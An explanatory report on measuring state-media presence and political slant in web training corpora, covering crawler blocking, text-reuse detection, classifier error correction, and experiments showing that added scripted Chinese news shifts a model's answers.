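The state-controlled share of pages rose in two jumps. In late 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. In 2024, the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* attributes the second jump to publishers blocking web crawlers. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from page counts. A change in which sites Common Crawl visits could also have contributed. Checking the current and archived robots.txt files of the 1,183 addresses would test the explanation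 more directly.

Other evidence on blocking fits this explanation. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) lists separate crawlers for Anthropic, Google, Meta and ByteDance, among others, but the one that matters for FineWeb is Common Crawl's CCBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5 percent of the million most visited websites blocked CCBot by September 2025. In Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' sample, between 40 and 50 percent of reputable news sites blocked it, compared with fewer than 5 percent of misinformation sites.

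Some sites also block crawlers regardless of what their robots.txt file says. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9 percent of reputable sites and 9.8 percent of misinformation sites blocked two Anthropic crawlers this way. Counts based on robots.txt alone therefore understate how much text crawlers cannot collect.

The quality of the news in the corpus also seems to have changed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's text from 2020 and 2025, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. Outlets rated high for factual reporting supplied 0.46 percent of the tokens in 2020 and 0.26 percent in 2025. The comparison doesn't prove that blocking caused the fall, but it suggests that the loss extends beyond public broadcasters.

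But blocking doesn't remove pages that Common Crawl has already saved. In FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb chosen for its educational quality, more than 20 percent of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that now bar Common Crawl from those pages. Summed across countries, WorldStateMedia's figures show that independent outlets supplied about 41 percent of its English pages over the whole period. A developer who trains on every crawl since 2013 gets that share, while one who uses only the newest crawl gets about 6 percent. The 93 percent figure is therefore more a warning about future corpora than a description of existing models' training data.

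### Searching for copied text

Suppose Belmark's foreign ministry writes a 400-word account of the downed plane and sends it to every newspaper in the country. A hotel in the capital then pastes part of it into the news page of its website. A search by web address would find the ministry's page but not the hotel's, and a model would learn from both.

In the first of six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched for text from what they call state-coordinated media in 189 million Chinese documents from CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus that also derives from Common Crawl. They used two collections of Chinese articles. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles, published from 2012 to 2022, that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches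 Xi Jinping's political ideas and distributes approved news.

They measured text reuse by counting the five-word sequences that two documents share and adjusting for length. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the score is:

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

The ministry's 400-word account has 396 five-word sequences. If the hotel's page is 900 words long and copies 150 words of the account in one block, the two share 146 sequences, and the score is 146 / √(396 × 896) ≈ 0.25. Waight and colleagues counted a score of 0.2 or higher as a match, so their method would catch this page. If the same 150 words were part of a 2,000-word page, the score would be 0.16 and the method would miss the page. It would also miss a page that changed every fifth word, because no five-word sequence would match. The method detects heavy copying and does not measure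 whether a page agrees with the government.

Two research assistants checked the cutoff by reading a sample of paired documents and judging whether one had copied the other or both had copied a third. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6 percent and the other in 94.8 percent. Their judgments agreed reasonably well (kappa of 0.66). So perhaps one in ten of the weakest matches is accidental, and the proportion falls as the score rises.

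More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched. Waight and colleagues ran the same test with 745,640 articles from Chinese Wikipedia, a collection of roughly similar size, and only 0.13 percent of the corpus matched.

The rate depended heavily on the subject. Documents that mentioned soccer or the weather matched about as often as the whole corpus. For documents that mentioned national leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the keyword. These figures are probably a better guide to what a model learns about Chinese politics than the overall 1.64 percent, because most of the corpus isn't about politics. The same reasoning applies to the 0.2 percent of English pages from state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* acknowledges that a comparison with news pages alone would be more appropriate,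 but doesn't calculate one.

Only 12.2 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 7.64 percent of all Chinese documents. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Waight and colleagues' list of 3,383 news sites was incomplete. The ten sites with the most matches included Xinhua and a news site belonging to the Communist Party's Beijing committee, but also a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Together, those ten sites had about 21,000 matches, less than 1 percent of the total, so removing them would leave nearly all the copied text in place.

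Searching by web address also finds text that this method misses. Waight and colleagues separately counted documents from two official Chinese domains, gov.cn and chinacourt.org, and found that they made up 1.65 percent of the Chinese documents. That is close to the share of documents that matched, but the two groups can't overlap much, because most matches were on other kinds of site. Together they would make up about 3 percent.

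The 1.64 percent for CulturaX is about eight times WorldStateMedia's 0.2 percent for Chinese, but this doesn't show that copying multiplies state text eightfold, because the two figures come from different corpora and count different things. WorldStateMedia's figure is for FineWeb-2, which has 636 million Chinese pages, more than three times as many as CulturaX. It includes every Chinese-language article on the site of any country's state media, whatever its subject, and about a quarter of those articles come from independent outlets. It leaves out ministries and courts, which aren't media. The CulturaX figure includes only text that overlaps with two collections from one government, on whatever site that text appears. The 12.2 percent is better evidence of how much state text is missed by counting web addresses, since it describes a single set of documents.

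A match also doesn't show that a page reprinted a government article. Most matching pages shared only some passages with the article, and many combined several items. Waight and colleagues think the matches come mainly from standardized official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet, and less from sites republishing scripts directly. A dissident who quoted a long official statement to rebut it could produce a match too.

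However, the total probably understates Beijing's influence, because the two collections capture only some of the ways the government shapes the news. When Waight and colleagues instead used 7.2 million Xinhua articles and transcripts of the state broadcaster's evening news, more documents matched. Neither method can detect what censors removed before the crawl. If Belmark's government deleted every post that mentioned its missile battery, the corpus would favour Belmark even though it contained no extra pages from its ministry.

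### The limits of outlet lists

WorldStateMedia applies its 2025 labels to pages from every year since 2013, although a label describes an outlet at one moment. This matters most for the United States, which has 15.7 million English pages in the dataset, more than any other country. The dataset labels 58.3 percent of them, or about 9.2 million, as controlled. American broadcasters therefore account for the largest body of "controlled" English text in the dataset, ahead of Russia's 8.3 million pages.

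These pages belong to the US Agency for Global Media, the federal agency responsible for Voice of America. State Media Monitor classed the agency as independent from 2022 to 2024 and as state-controlled from 2025. The reasons given in *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* include an executive order of March 2025 to dismantle the agency and the appointment of politically aligned leaders. Those are good reasons to change the label for 2025, but they have little bearing on an article that Voice of America published in 2014, which the dataset now counts as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share of English state-media pages still rises, but from 33 percent to 82 percent in 2025 rather than from 39 to 93.

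WorldStateMedia also applies the controlled label more broadly than its source does. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) limits the label to the federal broadcasters, Voice of America and the Office of Cuba Broadcasting. It says that corporations dependent on the agency's grants, such as Radio Free Europe and Radio Free Asia, need individual assessments. WorldStateMedia labels them all as controlled. Ideally, each article would carry its outlet's status in the year of publication, but State Media Monitor began only in 2021, so a researcher would have to reconstruct the ratings for most of the period.

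Outlets can also be missing from the list. It gives only each outlet's current address, so a broadcaster that moved to a new domain in 2018 may seem to have published little before then, which could create a false rise. Countries whose state media are mainly radio and television leave little text for a crawler to find. India, with more than a billion people, doesn't appear among the 136 countries. A government's allies can also publish through sites that no register of state media includes. One example is the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian sites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026).

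The largest omission is private media. State Media Monitor includes private outlets that a government has captured, but not ordinary commercial newspapers. If the privately owned Averland Courier and the state-owned Belmark Herald both slanted a story, an audit by web address would trace the Herald's article to Belmark but nothing to Averland. The five American newspapers that played down abuses by US allies on the Security Council, in Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott's study, were all privately owned. A low share of state media therefore doesn't mean that a corpus is balanced, and comparing countries by this measure understates the influence of those with large commercial presses.

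One possible remedy is to label every page by country, regardless of who owns the site. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) tried this for all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, using only each page's web address. The program looks for a language-and-country setting in the address, then checks the site against a table built from past crawls, and finally uses clues such as the national ending ".fr". It could assign a country or territory to only 25.61 percent of documents. An address ending in ".com" often gives no clue, which may explain why the largest labelled group is English pages from Britain rather than from the United States.

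The country labels that Al Ghussin and colleagues assign to web addresses are uncertain. For a sample of addresses at each level of confidence, they compared the label with the server's location and with the country declared in the page's code. Among the labels in which they had most confidence, 41.4 percent matched the declared country and 21.9 percent matched the server's location. Among the least certain labels from the table, the figures were 9.6 and 17.1 percent. A mismatch isn't always an error, since a newspaper in Cairo can rent a server in France. A page's origin can be defined in several ways, and none of these identifies the author's nationality or the government whose view the page favours.

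Text with the same country label can also come from very few publishers. Al Ghussin and colleagues grouped pages by language and country, and in 34 percent of the groups they analysed for subject matter, a single website supplied more than half of the documents. Some groups consisted entirely of one site, typically a multilingual portal or a site of machine-translated text that the program had assigned to one country. A researcher who treated such a group as a country's press would be measuring the output of one web company. The labels are more useful for gathering pages that might belong to a country's media before someone identifies the publishers.

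Knowing who published a page is not enough to tell whether it is slanted. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* includes among its sample articles an Azerbaijani state news agency's item about honey, a Qatari newspaper's report on English football and a South African site's notice of a new album by the Nigerian singer Davido. All three outlets count as controlled, but a model trained on a million such pages might learn nothing about whom to blame for a war. Governments also publish accurate casualty figures and treaty texts, which a model needs to describe a dispute correctly. Finding the pages that favour one side therefore requires reading what they contain about the states involved.

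## How can the content of a training corpus be scored for slant?

Nobody can read trillions of words, so auditors have a language model read a sample and estimate the rest, much as a pollster questions a few thousand voters. To find out how a corpus treats Averland and Belmark, an auditor would:

1. Draw a uniform random sample, so that every document has the same chance of selection.
2. Keep the documents about relations between states and drop the recipes and football reports.
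3. List the states that each remaining document names, counting "the Kremlin" as Russia.
4. Classify the document's stance toward each of those states as favourable, hostile or neutral.
5. Have people label some of the same documents without seeing the classifier's answers, and use their labels to measure its errors.
6. Add up the results for each state, correcting for those errors.
7. Give an interval that allows for both the luck of the draw and the uncertainty about the errors.

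The first step is to draw a random sample of documents. A corpus is too large to shuffle, but reservoir sampling can draw the sample in one pass. The program keeps the first 200,000 documents it reads. It then adds the *n*th document with probability 200,000/*n*, replacing a randomly chosen document already in the sample. The millionth document therefore has a one in five chance of being added, and every document is equally likely to be in the final sample.

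If every document counts equally, a 100-word notice affects a corpus's slant score as much as a 5,000-word report, although the report contains fifty times as much text. To measure the slant of the text a model trains on, an auditor should weight each document by its length and by how many times the developer repeats it in training.

For the sixth step, a simple summary is the net stance index:

net stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

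It runs from −1, when every document that takes a side is opposed, to +1. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon 2 model. They counted 475 documents that supported an open foreign policy and 307 that opposed one:

(475 − 307) / (475 + 307) = 168 / 782 ≈ +0.21

If the 782 documents are independent, the 95 percent interval is 0.21 ± 1.96 × √((1 − 0.21²) / 782), or about 0.15 to 0.28. The index leaves out neutral documents and does not show how many documents were counted. One favourable and three hostile documents give −0.5, as do 10,000 favourable and 30,000 hostile ones.

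Those 782 documents came from a sample of 194,335, so only 0.4 percent of pages took a side on foreign policy. Pages that take a side on one particular state must be much rarer. If one page in 10,000 does so for Belmark, a sample of 200,000 will contain about 20, and an index near zero would have an interval of ±0.44. A better method would be to search the whole corpus for pages that name Belmark and sample from those.

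### A worked case from domestic politics

Ceron and colleagues carried out most of these steps, but for left-right slant instead of slant toward states. They drew 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the main pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, and 200,000 from each of three other pretraining corpora. Removing non-English pages left about 175,000 to 474,000 documents in each sample.

Two language models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model gave a document a political lean, the document got that label. If the models gave opposite leans, it got Gemma's label. This rule finds more of the political pages but also labels more neutral pages as political.

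| Corpus | Model trained on it | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 (later stage) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

Political text was rarer but more lopsided in two of Olmo 3's post-training datasets, with ratios of 6.28 and 4.46. Ceron and colleagues also found that the stances in these datasets correlate with the answers of models trained on them.

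Classification errors limit how far we can trust the shares. On 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled, the pair of models identified 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. Missing more of the left-leaning articles would understate the lean to the left, but false positives have the opposite effect. The published figures imply that the models wrongly marked about 8 percent of the other articles as left-leaning and about 5 percent as right-leaning. Both rates are higher than the corresponding shares in every corpus in the table.

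The false-alarm rates must be lower on the web at large, where most pages have nothing to do with politics. The size of the difference is unknown because the test on web documents used 81 left-leaning pages, 64 right-leaning pages and no neutral ones. Even at a rate of 1 percent, false alarms would make up between a fifth and a third of the pages marked as left-leaning.

As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from news outlets with known leanings. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34 percent of RefinedWeb and right-leaning ones 0.22 percent. This supports the direction of the result, although the outlets were drawn from the most visited American news sites and included 74 left-leaning outlets but only 20 right-leaning ones.

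None of this measures slant toward particular states. Ceron and colleagues asked the models to look for Democratic or Republican viewpoints and gave "death tax" and "estate tax" as clues. Even their foreign policy category covers support for cooperation, trade, alliances and global institutions in general. An article that urges a country to join NATO and one that urges it to join a Chinese-led trade bloc would both count as support, so the +0.21 for RefinedWeb doesn't show which states the corpus favours.

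Foreign policy was also one of the harder subjects for human annotators. Two annotators labelled 200 documents on eight policy issues, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.89 on environmental protection but only 0.54 on foreign policy. Stance toward a state may be harder still, since a writer can despise a government but sympathise with the country it rules. Annotators would need instructions for labelling such cases. Each page would also need a separate label for each state it discusses, because writers often defend Averland by accusing Belmark.

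### How classifier error creates slant

Suppose that 9.3 percent of the pages about Averland are hostile to it, and that the same is true of Belmark. The classifier catches 80 percent of the hostile pages in both cases. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other pages about Averland and 8 percent of the other pages about Belmark, perhaps because it has learned to associate Belmark with missiles. The audit will then find:

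Averland: 0.80 × 9.3% + 0.05 × 90.7% = 12.0%

Belmark: 0.80 × 9.3% + 0.08 × 90.7% = 14.7%

The corpus treats the two states alike, but the audit shows a slant of 2.7 percentage points against Belmark. About half of the pages flagged as hostile to Belmark aren't hostile. A bigger sample wouldn't remove the false gap, which is already more than five standard errors from zero with 10,000 pages on each country. More pages would only make it look more certain.

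Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and they have used a correction since the 1970s. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to labels from language models:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

This gives (12.0 − 5) / (80 − 5) for Averland and (14.7 − 8) / (80 − 8) for Belmark. Both come to 9.3 percent.

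The correction needs separate error rates for each country. If the auditor used the average false-positive rate of 6.5 percent for both, the corrected shares would be 7.4 and 11.2 percent, and the correction would widen the false gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this mistake in comparisons of two models' test scores. In one case, shared error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

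Good overall accuracy doesn't rule out the problem. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, examined a program that looks for invented claims in chatbots' answers. Its overall F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases caught, was 0.916 out of 1, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 percent across six kinds of prompt. Some of that spread could be chance, because there were only 48 answers of each kind. But in a separate check on 300 matched cases, the program measured a difference of 9.3 points between two kinds of prompt, while a more careful language-model rater measured 2.3.

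Crayton also tried correcting each group with its own error rates. One difference was 3.2 points, but its interval was wide, from −14.6 to +19.7, because the error rates were based on so few answers.

The same would happen in the Tarn valley audit. If people had checked only 100 non-hostile pages per country, the corrected gap would be zero, plus or minus about 8 points, even if the detection rate were known exactly. Narrowing that margin to 1 point would take roughly 7,000 non-hostile pages per country. Human labelling is therefore likely to limit what an audit can establish far more than computing power will.

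*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes how to calculate the final interval. The study is about reviews of scientific papers, but its method would suit web pages. An auditor would resample whole websites, since pages from one site tend to be similar, and recalculate the observed share. The auditor would then draw new error rates at random from the range consistent with the human labels and use them to correct the share. After 10,000 repetitions of these steps, the middle 95 percent of the corrected shares would form the interval.

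Ceron and colleagues estimate that the left-to-right ratio in Dolma 3 is between 1.73 and 1.82. This interval is narrow partly because it accounts only for variation in which documents were sampled, and not for classifier error.

### Classifiers with a national bias

Unequal error rates across countries are a problem in this field. A toxicity classifier described in *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT* (2021) was much more likely to flag harmless comments if they mentioned Afghanistan, Iraq or Iran. In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) swapped names from different countries into the same tweets. This changed the predictions of widely used classifiers by up to 23 percent for hate speech and up to 60 percent for negative emotions such as anger.

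Those classifiers are older and simpler, but larger models react to nationality too. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements. All four gave lower ratings when told that the author was "a person from China". The effect was largest on international relations, where the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave ratings 24 percent lower than for unattributed text. It rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when the author was "a person" and 0 percent when the author was Chinese, on the ground that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle.

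An auditor should remove the web address, byline and outlet's name before classification. The classifier still has to identify which country the page criticises, so the auditor should replace the countries' names with placeholders such as "Country A" and "Country B". Abboud and colleagues found that their own results held up when they masked text in this way. The auditor can also run a role swap, which exchanges the two countries' names. If the swap changes the score for hostility toward the accused side, the classifier is reacting to the name.

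Scoring the same text with several classifiers helps to show how much the result depends on the choice of classifier. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) ran three classifiers on BBC and Guardian coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and the shifts in political leaning they detected depended partly on where each model set the boundaries between its labels. But a Chinese model and an American one won't necessarily have opposite biases, as DeepSeek's ratings show.

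Classifiers may also miss more attacks on civilians when the accused is a government. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had small language models sort reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon by type of event, and compared the results with ACLED, a database of armed conflict. In Nigeria, Mistral 7B caught attacks on civilians 22.5 percentage points less often when the attackers were state forces. A model that Muki and Owolabi trained on 81,104 African conflict events showed no clear gap in Nigeria, but in Cameroon it wrongly reported attacks on civilians 8.4 points more often when state forces were involved.

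All the models were less accurate on Cameroon than on Nigeria. Llama 3.2, for example, got 69 percent of Cameroonian events right and 79 percent of Nigerian ones.

Differences in the classifier's accuracy between languages have the same effect. If the classifier caught only 60 percent of hostile pages in Belmark's language, with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, a true share of 9.3 percent would appear as 10.1 percent instead of the 12.0 percent found in English. Bias can also change direction between languages. *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing* (Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues, 2023) tested models with sentences such as "This Greek person is neutral". A Turkish model treated the sentence as more positive when it described a Turk than when it described a Greek, and a Dutch model did the reverse.

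The auditor would therefore need error rates for every combination of country and language. Ten countries in five languages make 50 combinations, and at 7,000 pages each that means 350,000 human labels. A realistic audit would compare a few countries in one or two languages.

### Accurate reports of hostile acts

A classifier can score accurate bad news as slant even if it applies its labels without error. The joint commission on the Tarn valley found that Belmark's side fired first in 14 of 18 exchanges. If a corpus contained one accurate, opinion-free report of each exchange, a classifier that treats "Belmark opened fire" as hostile to Belmark would count 14 pages against Belmark and 4 against Averland.

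Something similar probably affects the scores that Köksal and colleagues calculated for the training text of BERT, an early language model from Google. They averaged the positivity of all sentences that mentioned each of 30 nationalities and ethnic groups, hiding the group's name from the classifier. Syrians scored lowest, at 0.55, and Americans highest, at 0.72. Vietnamese people also scored among the lowest, which Köksal and colleagues attribute mostly to text about the Vietnam War. A sentence about the bombing of Aleppo is negative whoever writes it, and may well be sympathetic to Syrians.

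Scores like these also vary by source. In C4, a large web corpus, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found a gap of 7.5 percent between the sentiment of text mentioning "Jewish" and text mentioning "Arab". The gap was 4.5 percent in New York Times articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. An average for the whole corpus can therefore depend on which outlets supplied the most pages.

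Political scientists can separate acts from opinions by event coding, in which they record who did what to whom, as in "Belmark, shot at, Averland", under a fixed set of categories. The scheme used in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) first divides cooperation from conflict and then words from deeds, so announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat and staging one as a protest.

An auditor could record each event in one column and the writer's judgement of it in another. If writers condemned 7 of Belmark's 14 attacks and 2 of Averland's 4, they condemned half of each state's attacks, even though there are more hostile pages about Belmark. This comparison tests how writers judge the events they report. The auditor would still need the commission's log to check whether they reported the right events.

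### Russian and Ukrainian state media on Crimea

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* compares the facts reported by the state-controlled media of Russia and Ukraine. The researchers used language models to break 269,001 articles into single statements that make sense on their own, and instructed the models to discard opinion, speculation and editorial comment. They then grouped similar statements into topics and compared how much of each topic came from each country.

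The English-language corpus contained 215,984 articles from Russian outlets but only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, and all but 17 of the Ukrainian articles came from one agency, Ukrinform. More than 1,100 of the 1,476 English topics contained no Ukrainian statements. Russian outlets supplied between 95 and 99 percent of the statements in most of the ten topics about Crimea.

Ukraine supplied less than 2 percent of the English articles, so a 5 percent share of a topic is more than twice what the size of its output would suggest, and does not necessarily mean that Ukrainian outlets neglected Crimea. Their share was even larger on two topics. They supplied 17.6 percent of the statements about Russia's seizure of three Ukrainian vessels near the Kerch Strait in 2018, and 21.2 percent of those about the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, which Russia banned.

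Articles in Russian and Ukrainian allow a fairer comparison, because each side supplied about 430,000 statements. Here the shares can be read directly:

| Topic | Share from Russian outlets | Share from Ukrainian outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge over the Kerch Strait | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| 2014 referendum | 64.6% | 35.4% |
| 2018 Kerch Strait incident | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| North Crimean Canal | 35.3% | 64.7% |
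| Crimean Tatar Mejlis | 31.9% | 68.1% |

Russian and Ukrainian outlets differed in which topics they selected when covering Crimea. Russian outlets wrote more about what Russia had built there and the vote it held, while Ukrainian outlets wrote more about the Tatars' representatives and the dispute over the peninsula's water supply.

The two sides' wording also differed after the models removed opinion. In the English articles, one side wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and the other that Russia "annexed" it. One account of a 2018 incident said that Ukrainian boats "illegally traversed the Russian maritime border", while the other said that Russian ships fired on the boats and seized them. Since the models were told to discard editorial comment, the articles themselves are probably more slanted than the extracted statements. Comparisons between the English and native-language results are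 less reliable, because different models extracted the two sets.

The researchers also looked for the questions that best separate the two countries' English articles on Crimea. With a language model's help, they wrote 19 yes-or-no questions. For each article, a program chose the question whose answer was expected to most reduce the uncertainty about which country the article came from, then used the answer to choose the next question, for up to ten rounds. It chose "Does the article describe Crimea as part of Russia?" for 93.9 percent of the sampled articles, and a question about whether the article mainly discussed diplomatic negotiations for 85.7 percent. If every article went through all ten rounds, the average question would be chosen for about 53 percent.

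These percentages show how useful a question was, not how either side answered it, so they don't mean that 93.9 percent of articles described Crimea as Russian. Not every useful question is a sign of slant, either. An outlet can write more about negotiations because its government takes part in more of them.

The imbalance in English also shows how much a score depends on weighting. If every article took its own government's side, the net stance index across all 220,050 English articles would be 0.96 in Russia's favour. Giving each country equal weight would make it zero. The unweighted figure is closer to what a model would learn from these articles, though equal weighting treats the two governments more fairly. Neither figure describes a whole training corpus, because most of its English text about Crimea probably comes from private newspapers, encyclopedias and forums.

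## Does state-coordinated text in training data change a model's answers?

In a controlled experiment, Waight and colleagues trained a small open model on a few thousand extra passages of news that the Chinese government had scripted, and the model then answered most questions about China more favourably than before. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run that experiment on ChatGPT or Claude, so the evidence for commercial models is indirect. These models can complete the Chinese government's stock phrases, and they describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English.

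The search for copied text in CulturaX was the first of the team's six studies. The other five test what such text does.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

A model can sometimes reproduce a passage that appeared many times in its training data, so its output gives clues about data the developer keeps secret. For their second study, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word sequences that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages, and 1,000 that were typical of the other pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each sequence and compared its continuation with the real ending.

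They measured the edit distance between the two texts, which is the number of characters one must add, delete or replace to turn one into the other, and divided it by the length of the longer text. They counted a phrase as memorised if the result was below 0.4, which allows up to seven changes in an ending of 20 characters.

Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary web phrases. Some of these matches are loose. In one, the original describes countries that want to develop while keeping their independence, but the model wrote about keeping their distinctive culture. With a stricter cutoff of 0.2, the rate fell by about half.

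The state phrases were harder to guess than the others, yet the models completed them at least as often. The researchers checked this because a model might complete a predictable phrase without having memorised a particular text, just as most English speakers could finish "ladies and". They looked up each ten-word opening in a sample of 9.5 million Chinese web pages and calculated the entropy of its endings, which is zero if the opening always continues in the same way and rises as the endings become more varied. The median was 0.836 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the others.

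A model that completes a slogan could have learned it from many sources, since ministries, schools and companies all repeat the same formulas. The researchers therefore also tested the models on three-sentence passages, chosen at random from 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. Between them, the models reproduced the second half of 37 passages, or about 0.6 percent. Many of these were formulaic too, such as Xi Jinping's telegrams of condolence after a plane crash in Moscow and the explosion in Beirut. But it would be hard to produce whole sentences like these without having seen the articles or copies of them.

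This is good evidence that commercial models were trained on state-coordinated text, but it isn't evidence that the text changed the opinions in their answers, since a model can repeat a slogan and still criticise the government that wrote it.

### Adding scripted news to a model

To test for an effect on opinions, Waight and colleagues changed the training data themselves. They started with Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and gave it continued pretraining, which means further practice at predicting the next word in chosen documents. They made three versions, each with a different kind of Chinese text:

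| Added text | Source | Matched to the scripted news by |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted news | Newspaper articles traced to government scripts | – |
| Other state-controlled news | Unscripted articles from the same set of 46 newspapers | Broad topic, year and length |
| General web text | CulturaX pages with little or no overlap with state-coordinated articles | Length |

The researchers saved each version after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so even the full 64,000 contained under 33 million tokens, compared with the trillions that developers use for pretraining. The researchers then gave every saved version the same short post-training on 6,706 instructions, mostly in English.

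The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, for example whether its courts are trustworthy or whether Mao Zedong did more good than harm. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model that had received the post-training but no extra Chinese text, and chose the answer more favourable to China. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would choose each version's answers about half the time.

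After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. This score measures how often its answers were more favourable, not by how much, so a model whose answers all became very slightly more favourable would score 100 percent.

Web text and unscripted state-controlled news also made answers more favourable, but less so than scripted news. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web text both answered that it is. The version trained on unscripted news answered that it isn't, and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country". Not every answer followed this order, and the averages are much better evidence than individual examples. Asked whether local elections in China are fair, the web-text version answered yes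 without reservation, while the version trained on unscripted news cited unfair rules and government influence.

### Why the three-way comparison matters

This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers controlled what a model learned. Their other tests used finished commercial models, whose training differed in many unknown ways. Here the three versions had the same starting model, number of examples, training settings and post-training, so only the added text can explain a systematic difference between them.

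A before-and-after test with scripted news alone would have been much weaker, because it could not have ruled out two other explanations. Any Chinese text might make a model's answers more favourable to China, since people who write in Chinese tend to see the country more favourably than people who write in English. Chinese news in general might also do so, through its formal style and its reports of official achievements. Training other versions of the model on Chinese web text and on unscripted news made it possible to measure these effects. Scripted news had a larger effect than either, so something about the scripted articles themselves must matter.

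It's less clear what about the scripted articles causes the extra effect. The topic categories were as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may have contained more about Xi Jinping and less about topics such as road repairs. The extra effect could therefore come from what the government chose to cover as well as from how it worded the coverage. Both are forms of state influence. The comparison with unscripted articles underestimates that influence, because the government also controls the newspapers that supplied them.

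The published error bars account for the choice of questions but not for chance differences between training runs. However, the result is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was much the same when the researchers used a smaller update to the model and when they repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The added text changed answers in Chinese far more than answers in English, and it barely changed answers about other countries. The scripted news also had a large effect on answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and a smaller one on answers in Korean. All three share characters, and therefore tokens, with the simplified Chinese of the added articles, and Japanese shares more than Korean does.

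### How continued pretraining differs from pretraining from scratch

Ideally, researchers would train two large models from scratch on the same corpus, one with the state-coordinated text and one without it, but Waight and colleagues considered this too expensive. Their cheaper experiment probably exaggerates the effect of each document.

In an ordinary corpus, other text dilutes state-coordinated text. About 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state-coordinated media, so training on that corpus would include roughly 390,000 Chinese documents for every 6,400 that matched. Many of the others would shift the model's answers in other directions. The experimental model, by contrast, was trained on its 6,400 scripted examples one after another.

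The new articles also came last in Llama 2's training. Training keeps adjusting the same internal numbers, so later text can partly overwrite what a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Finally, Llama 2 had learned so little Chinese that there was hardly anything to offset the articles' influence.

CulturaX contains more than 3.1 million matching documents, nearly 500 times as many as the 6,400 examples that produced the large shift. That quantity may offset some of the dilution, but nobody knows how much.

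When the researchers translated their post-training instructions into Chinese, the scripted news had a smaller effect. Commercial developers do much more post-training than this. If much of it is in Chinese, it could remove some of the slant a model learned from its corpus, though post-training could also add slant. The experiment therefore shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but it can't establish how much such text affects ChatGPT's answers about China.

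### The same question in Chinese and English

If Chinese text mainly affects answers in Chinese, a commercial model trained on state-coordinated articles should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this prediction in their fourth study. Because both answers come from the same model, with the same owner and general policies, any gap between them must come from something that differs between the languages, and training text is an obvious candidate.

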